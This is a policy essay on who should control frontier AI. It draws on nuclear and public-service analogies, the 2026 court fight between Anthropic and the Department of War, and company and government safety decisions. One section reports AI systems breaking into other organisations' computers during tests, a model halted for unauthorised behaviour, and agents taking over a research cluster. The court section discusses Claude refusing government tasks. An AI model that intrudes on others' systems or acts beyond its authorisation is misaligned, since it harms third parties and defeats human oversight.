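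Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and safety of civilian reactors, while a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and the weapons plants. The weapons plants still had no outside regulator, so the violations continued. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats bomb factory in Colorado, and Rockwell, the company that ran it, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The comparison is imperfect because reactors and bomb factories are different, but it suggests that separating the regulator from the operator mattered more than public ownership.

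Private companies, including DuPont and General Electric at Hanford, ran most of the weapons plants from the beginning. The government owned the sites, decided what to produce and generally covered the companies' costs, so the commission was the steward. But company employees did much of the work, so the contamination does not show that government employees are careless.

It is also unclear whether a private steward would have done better. From 1966 to 1972 a private company reprocessed nuclear fuel at West Valley, New York. It then decided that meeting new safety requirements would cost too much and withdrew, leaving the state with about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid. Federal taxpayers have paid for most of the clean-up. The government, unlike the company, has remained to clean up its own site at Hanford.

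### Public control of nuclear weapons

The same history contains the best argument for public control. Hart and colleagues ask what would happen if a private company owned the country's nuclear weapons and had a contract to use them as the government directed. No contract could cover every crisis, so in an emergency the company could find a gap and refuse to act until the government paid an enormous sum, or even threaten to use the weapons itself.

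A general could attempt the same thing, as military coups show, but a government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him. It would have to wait for a private owner to break the contract, and by then it might be too late. This argument depends only on the government's power to act early, not on officials having better motives than executives.

The American government's record with nuclear weapons is good so far in the respect that matters most, since none has exploded by accident or without authority in about 80 years. There have been narrow escapes, such as in 1961, when a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. Public control also let governments bargain over the weapons, as they did in 1963 when they agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere. We can't compare this record with a private one, because no country has let a company decide when to use nuclear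 weapons.

Hart and colleagues nonetheless favour private companies for producing weapons in general. The government can specify how far a missile must fly and test whether it does, and better designs are worth a great deal. Under their theory, a private company should therefore make the weapon and the government should control its use.

### How much of this applies to AI

The problem of hard-to-specify quality applies fully to AI. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer can train the model to refuse those and similar requests, but dismiss the staff who look for unlisted dangers. The model would pass the test but might be less safe than before. Similarly, Stockholm's private ambulances arrived sooner, but more of their patients died. Hart and colleagues note that one can treat regulation as an incomplete contract, so the argument holds even when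 the government is not the customer.

The possible losses are also larger than in Hart and colleagues' model, which assumes that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves. If a developer saves $50 million by shortening its tests, and this adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion accident, the expected harm is $500 million, ten times the saving. A government that knew about the cut would want to prevent it. Under a contract, it might have to pay the developer to cooperate, but a regulator who could change the rules would not have to pay.

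However, innovation is very important in AI, which in the model favours private ownership. A public laboratory that never cut costs in harmful ways might also never develop the better safety methods that a private one would have found. Public researchers might have stronger incentives than the prison managers in the model, since the best researchers are hard to replace, but only if government pay rules let them benefit from that. The potential damage and the value of innovation are both very high, so AI resembles the second row of the first table, where a small change in the numbers reverses the answer. Using the model as a simple argument for nationalising AI overlooks the value of innovation, and using it as one for leaving AI alone overlooks the potential damage.

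The statistical studies transfer much less well to AI. Sweden and the United States have many ambulances, nursing homes and water utilities doing similar work, and their failures are common enough to compare. Knutsson and Tyrefors could detect a 1.4 per cent difference in deaths because almost a third of the patients died within three years anyway. There are only a few frontier developers, and the worst accidents would be rare. If one developer had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another had a 2 per cent chance, each would more likely than not go 30 years without one, and nobody could tell from their records which was safer.

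Customers also matter more in AI than in any of these services, and they can switch to a rival when ordinary quality falls. The model's pessimistic conclusion about private owners therefore applies mainly to dangers that fall on other people or that buyers can't detect.

Konisky and Teodoro's findings about punishment would apply to a public AI laboratory that answered to a separate safety regulator. Closing or fining the laboratory would hurt the government that owned it, and the laboratory's managers could appeal to the president or to Congress. But public utilities are hard to punish partly because people can't do without them, and a private developer can become almost as hard to punish for the same reason. If the armed forces, hospitals and banks all depended on one company's models, a regulator could not shut that company down.

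The nuclear comparison is weakest on physical control because code is much easier to copy than plutonium, as critics of Baig and Annett's case for nationalisation have pointed out. It applies better to the conflict of roles, since the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which are to help run the government's cyber test of frontier models, also want to use powerful AI. They may have the best expertise for the job, but the Atomic Energy Commission had the best nuclear experts in the country, and their doubts about reactor safety did little good until people outside the commission could question them in public.

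## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon also buys powerful AI, and in early 2026 it fell out with one of its suppliers over what it could do with the product. Anthropic said it was protecting Americans from mass surveillance and unreliable weapons. The administration said it was protecting them from a company that wanted a veto over their armed forces. The argument ended up in court, so outsiders can now read emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, and the courts used that name.)

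### From a contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic already had a Top Secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. It had also relaxed its usual terms for the department, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

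In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

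Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would treat Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it too dangerous to use.

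Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

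The formal determinations came afterwards, on 3 March, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Lin found that the only analysis behind one of these designations was a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Who should set the terms

The government's best argument came from Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, who said that no private company should set the terms for national-security systems. This is a form of the legitimacy argument, since voters chose the president and Congress, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If AI makes old surveillance law inadequate, Congress can change the law for every supplier at once. A contractual prohibition also gives the company a say in how the prohibition is interpreted, and people can disagree about when surveillance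 becomes "mass" surveillance or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous.

Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that call. The department wanted roughly the arrangement that Hart and colleagues recommend for weapons, in which private companies make them and the government controls their use.

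However, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful and the operations are secret. Congress can also take years to update a law. Lewin explains who should write the rules, but this offers little protection to people under surveillance before those rules exist.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline uses it thinks are unsafe or wrong, but safety objections and moral objections need different defences. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails, which helps it judge the partly technical question of whether Claude is safe enough to choose targets. It has no special expertise on whether mass surveillance is wrong, which is a moral and political question, so it can defend that refusal only by claiming the freedom of any business to turn down work.

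That freedom does little harm when the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, by refusing it would have decided for the whole country whether the armed forces could use AI in these ways, and Lewin's objection would be much stronger.

Dean Ball took a middle view, arguing that the government could cancel the contract but not punish the company. Neither side would then have to accept the other's terms. Anthropic had already offered to leave, so the lawsuits were mostly about where to draw the line between cancelling a contract and punishing a supplier. The government's measures ranged from cancellation to punishment.

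| Measure | Whom it affected | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the department's own use of Claude | The department | Nobody disputed its right to do this |
| Exclusion under a 2018 law (section 4713) | The department and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |
| Exclusion under an older law (section 3252) | Suppliers to national-security systems | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
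| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company doing business with the military | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's memo, in which he counted the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

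The government's main technical argument had failed by then. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the model stays the same until the department tests and approves a replacement. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

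Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought this meant covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found no sign that Hegseth had properly considered less drastic measures, as the law required.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that "manipulate" need not imply a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, whether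 the statute applied depended on Anthropic's conduct rather than its motive.

On this reading, Anthropic could restrict installed models without having access to them, because it could build the restrictions in during training. Katsas noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

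The two courts interpreted the same two incidents differently. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with Claude's refusals in 2025. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas described this as a dispute that left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed, while Lin described it as a question that led to no action. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

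The different wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement between the appeals court and Lin, but not their disagreement about retaliation. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. According to the National Law Review, the majority noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that officials did not really fear sabotage.

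Both courts have a point. The department had demanded the contract term for months before the argument became public, so Anthropic's refusal alone might have led it to exclude the company from military work. The refusal makes it much harder to explain the wider orders, which also covered civilian agencies and private business unrelated to defence. The appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion. The rulings still conflict, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and Lin found the one she reviewed retaliatory.

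Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's reading of the statute. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should mean something similar. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The National Law Review cites a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. That ability alone might count as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading. Henderson's objection is strong, because a power that covers nearly every supplier lets officials choose whom to use it against.

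Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, wrote that such petitions usually fail but thought this one had a better chance than most.

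Anthropic has a permanent injunction from a court in California, but its exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Defence contractors must still keep Claude out of work that the exclusion covers.

### What each side had to gain

Anthropic's refusal did not obviously serve its financial interest. Hegseth had told the company the consequences of refusing, and it later estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

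But the refusal may also have helped the business. A reputation for keeping its word on safety could attract customers and researchers. The $200 million contract was small for a company of this size. The appeals court noted reports that Anthropic's value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and the contract was worth about 0.02 per cent of that. In his memo, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. That could be true even if Amodei meant everything he said, because refusing could both follow his principles and bring publicity.

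According to a news report that the government cited, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the safety measures in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal were "safety theater". He may have been right, but he also had an interest in criticizing a competitor.

The limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and Anthropic was willing to let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. This is a reasonable position for an American supplier to the American military, but it meant that foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, had no protection in Anthropic's terms against being watched with Claude.

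The department's demand to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose is easy to explain without selfishness, since a department preparing for war has good reason to want equipment that works in every situation the law allows. But an agency that simply disliked outside limits would make the same demand, so we can't infer the motive from the demand alone.

The punishment is better evidence of motive. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, he would have had little reason to consider forcing it to supply more of them. A fear of sabotage also doesn't fit with Michael's email about a deal or with the events of April, when senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports that month said the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using it.

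Making an example of one supplier would discourage others from refusing the department's terms or criticising it, which would benefit officials whether or not it benefited the public. Lin concluded that the aim was to make an example of Anthropic, while the appeals court accepted national security as the reason for the exclusion it reviewed. The case therefore supports the public-choice warning that officials may use public powers for their own ends, though the orders of 27 February support it more strongly than the earlier demand does.

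It is less clear that the orders served a narrow interest, because that depends on their total harms and benefits. The orders took away a tool that agencies had praised, and they frightened other contractors. The possible benefit is a military that can count on its software. Nobody has measured that benefit, which might be large or close to zero.

### Who restrained whom

Lin was the most effective check on the government. On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, she temporarily blocked both his order and Hegseth's measures under section 3252. By then the Treasury and several other agencies had already stopped using Claude. Voters could not respond until the November elections, which did not include the presidency.

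The appeals court restrained the government much less, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Party loyalty does not fully explain the order. Trump had appointed two of the three judges, Katsas and Rao, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) lists the third, Henderson, who later dissented, among the judges behind it.

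Congress influenced the dispute mainly through laws it had passed years earlier. Anthropic won under the statute that refers to an "adversary" and lost under the one that refers to "any person." Section 3252 also required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent them included no such explanation. A duty to inform Congress is a weak check if an official can leave out the required explanation and act anyway.

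Competition among AI developers limited Anthropic more than it limited the government. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that other developers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not prevent the use of other companies' models. Bostrom's two-veto design has the same weakness when several companies compete. But competition also undermined the government's case for harsh measures, because the government could protect itself by buying from another supplier.

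Employees could speak out but had little power. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, although OpenAI stood to gain from its rival's exclusion. In California, a brief from 38 people at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. Lin cited that brief as evidence of harm to free speech, but it did not change the terms their employers had accepted.

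Trade associations of government contractors also backed Anthropic in court, because their members feared that the government could treat them the same way. Self-interest worked here as Madison hoped, with companies defending a limit on government that they needed for their own protection. They had much less reason to defend the people whom AI surveillance might affect.

### One dispute as evidence

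A single case should shift the odds between two theories only a little. Suppose officials punish an uncooperative AI supplier in 40 per cent of such disputes under one theory and 20 per cent under another. Someone who thought the theories equally likely should favour the first by two to one after seeing one punishment. Even that shift is too large if the case is unusual. The public mostly hears about disputes that go badly, because those that end quietly don't produce rulings like the 59-page one in this case.

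The case also cannot show how much of the outcome was due to the institutions and how much to the people running them. Under the same laws, another president might have cancelled the contract and said nothing more, or another chief executive might have accepted the department's terms, as several did.

The stated aim of Anthropic's prohibitions was to protect people outside the company, but a general right to refuse government work would also cover companies with worse aims. If a supplier had barred the government from using its model to investigate fraud by the supplier's own investors, that right would have protected a few people at everyone else's expense, and Lewin's argument would have been much more attractive.

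It is also unknown whether the prohibitions would have prevented any harm. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, and the most important operations are likely to be classified. The prohibition on mass surveillance protected nobody and hardly hindered the department if it never wanted to use AI that way. If it did, or if a refusal by Claude would one day have led to soldiers' deaths, the public may not find out for decades.

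## How AI companies and the US government acted in 2025 and 2026

The military contract was one of many decisions in 2025 and 2026 in which a company or an official had to weigh private interests against everyone else's. The most informative are those in which the decision-maker had to give up a lot to be cautious, or in which the public wanted something the decision-maker did not.

### What the public wants

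In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. They ran the survey in December 2025, before the AI incidents of summer 2026, and published the results in July 2026.

Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal promoted either innovation or people's safety, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

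Across all the pairs, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, but they chose government proposals only 3 points more often than company ones. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim or came from the same source. When one proposal came from government and the other from companies, people chose the government's about 53 per cent of the time.

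Americans preferred both safety and government authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and for AI in the workplace there was no clear preference across the seven countries. The public seems to want caution much more than it wants government to be in charge of it. The experiment did not cover who should own frontier AI companies or be able to veto their releases.

More recent US polls also show public support for caution. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", AP reported. By the November election, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted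 the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slowed development.

Majority opinion is an imperfect measure of the broad interest because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. If a rule gives 60 people $10 each and costs 40 people $100 each, most people favour it, but the group loses $3,400 overall. Polls of Americans also leave out foreigners and future generations, and most people have had little reason to study how companies train AI. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or a catastrophe, and each worry calls for a different policy. A decision that goes against the polls is therefore a reason to suspect that a narrow interest influenced it, but doesn't prove that one did.

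### A dropped pledge and a summer of accidents

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic's owners gained from the change, because a pause would have cost them sales. How much everyone else lost depends on what competitors would have done, which nobody can observe. A pause by Anthropic alone would have protected few people if competitors had released equally dangerous models anyway, but the public lost a real safeguard if some of them would have paused too. Either way, Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a safety promise on its own authority, which makes its other promises less credible.

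Two days later Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, at a possible cost of several billion dollars. The same people gave up one expensive commitment and kept another in the same week, which is hard to explain if the company always follows its principles or always puts money first.

In the summer, several companies had to decide how to respond when their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, Google admitted that Gemini had broken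 into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

These accidents harmed the organisations whose computers the systems entered and anyone who could have taken precautions sooner. Google benefited from four months without bad publicity, although it is unclear for how much of that time it knew about the attacks. Anthropic's search was more candid, but it came after OpenAI's announcement had made it likely that journalists would question every developer.

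OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

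These pauses hurt investors and would-be customers but protected people whose computers the model might have attacked. But an AI agent that ignores its instructions could also drive away customers and expose OpenAI to lawsuits, so a purely selfish company might have held it back too. A better test of motives would be a model that worked well for its buyers and endangered only other people. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI has ever held back such a model. They also don't know everything about the accidents. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath about an incident in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

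### Two statements on one day

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the whole frontier.

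Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called for mandatory testing in June. The speed limit would stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop the next one until people had studied it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90.

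Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

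Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even with six weeks of complete inactivity, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks.

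A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asks its rivals to make the same commitment.

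Amodei's proposal would let a regulator block a company from releasing a model. OpenAI's statement focuses on standards that developers would share, which would leave more of the decision to the companies as a group.

### Public spirit and the other explanations

Amodei may believe what he writes. He was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and says the company has often given up revenue for its mission. But several other motives could also explain his statements.

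One is reputation, which Amodei openly treats as part of his strategy. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This can work well, but much less so for practices that job applicants can't see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports evaluators inside the companies but doubts that the AI developers have given them the full access they promised, partly because the developers have trade secrets to protect.

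Fear of lawsuits could also make a company cautious, since evidence of careful conduct is useful in court. However, a company mainly interested in avoiding lawsuits would ask for the legal protection that Ball's scheme would give companies in return for following the rules. Amodei instead argues that companies that comply with a new AI law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

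The timing gives reason to suspect that the stock offering influenced the delay. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record. It announced the delay 11 days later, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. A new stock can move that much for many reasons, but the rise does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice. Anthropic also had new products to sell in the meantime, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

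The explanation closest to public-choice theory is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it.

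Amodei's waiting period fits this theory only partly. It would apply to models that advance the frontier, so a start-up well behind the leaders would be free to keep working. But it could protect the leaders from each other. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake the other, and neither succeeds. If both agreed to go at half the speed, each might save several billion dollars without losing customers. The public would get better products later, but would benefit if the slower pace prevented a disaster.

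Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements like that between rivals, and OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when companies share information. Sharing safety results could save lives, but companies could use the same meetings to form a cartel. Someone outside the companies would need to check that the thresholds were based on danger, not commercial convenience.

It is therefore impossible to say how much public spirit contributed to the two statements. Their effect on the public depends more on whether the commitments last than on the motives behind them. Anthropic can end its delay whenever it is satisfied, and it has already dropped its earlier pledge. The delay also does not bind Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

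Some critics think Anthropic's CEO asks for too little in calling for an AI slowdown. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligence, replied that society should prohibit AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

### What the federal government did

In late September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. AP reports that he sees the industry as critical for global competition and for driving the American stock market. The owners of AI companies, including anyone holding their shares, gained the most from his refusal to slow development. If the risks are as serious as the companies say, that refusal left everyone else less safe.

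His motive is uncertain too. The polls were against him, so he was not simply following majority opinion. He may have been serving wealthy donors, or trying to support share prices, which affect his own fortune and millions of Americans' pensions. But he may also have been right that a slower United States would be weaker against China. Amodei rejects a full pause for a similar reason. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would usually use up more than a tenth of the lead. Nobody knows whether China would also slow down if the United States did.

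The September accord gave the administration something to announce without requiring a vote in Congress. The companies agreed to internal controls, board supervision and external audits, but avoided binding rules. The accord gives no new legal rights to people harmed by a company that breaks its commitments. Amodei credits it with encouraging other companies to accept evaluators like Anthropic's. It is not yet clear whether the accord has led any company to do something it would not have done anyway.

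In June, however, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit a release and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from both companies about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Trump resisted general rules while his administration kept the power to intervene case by case. An official who valued his own discretion would act this way, but so would one who thought any fixed rule would soon be out of date.

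In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing any federal rules in return. The plan would have freed AI developers from a growing number of state laws and deprived residents of whatever protection those laws gave them. Amodei campaigned against it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

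### What the states did

SB 53, California's frontier AI law of September 2025, requires large developers to be more open about safety and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. The article also cites reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters.

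David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture that harms start-ups. This is a weak objection to SB 53, since the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over its large rivals if it already did most of what the law required. The law gave the public more information, but perhaps not much. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for the state and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The September 2026 laws on auditors go further than SB 53.

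In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The state's association of social workers supported the law. The case resembles Ball's example of lawyers who want to review AI-drafted wills, because the people who would lose business to a cheaper service helped to restrict it.

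The law may still be a good one. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal patient can do terrible harm, and therapists know more about that danger than most people do. The law protected some patients, but it also protected therapists from competition, and people who cannot afford a therapist lost a cheap alternative. Whether the law serves a narrow interest depends on how often such chatbots help people and how often they hurt them, which nobody has measured well.

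### What the November election may change

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and the people who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado won seats in Congress.

The result reflected more than voters' views on AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the cost of living and the war in Iran had also angered voters. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. Still, a former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

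The new majorities are too small to make law without Republican help:

| To do this | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster (delay by a Senate minority) | 60 in the Senate | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House | 11 in the Senate and up to 40 in the House |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because several Republican senators already want tougher rules. He doubts that a strong bill could get 67. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and AP found no consensus on which proposals a final law should include or whether it should override state laws.

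Without having to override a veto, Congress can hold hearings, reject the president's nominees for jobs that involve AI, and attach provisions to spending bills that he would find hard to refuse. Hearings would be especially useful for asking about what the companies' statements leave open, such as what evidence OpenAI has that it can still monitor its models. But none of these powers would let Congress stop a company from releasing a particular model.

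### What the companies' money was for

Companies have been spending more on lobbying as regulation has become more likely. The figures below come from federal filings. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of the year come via Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | Lobbying, July to September 2026 | Lobbying, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
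| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

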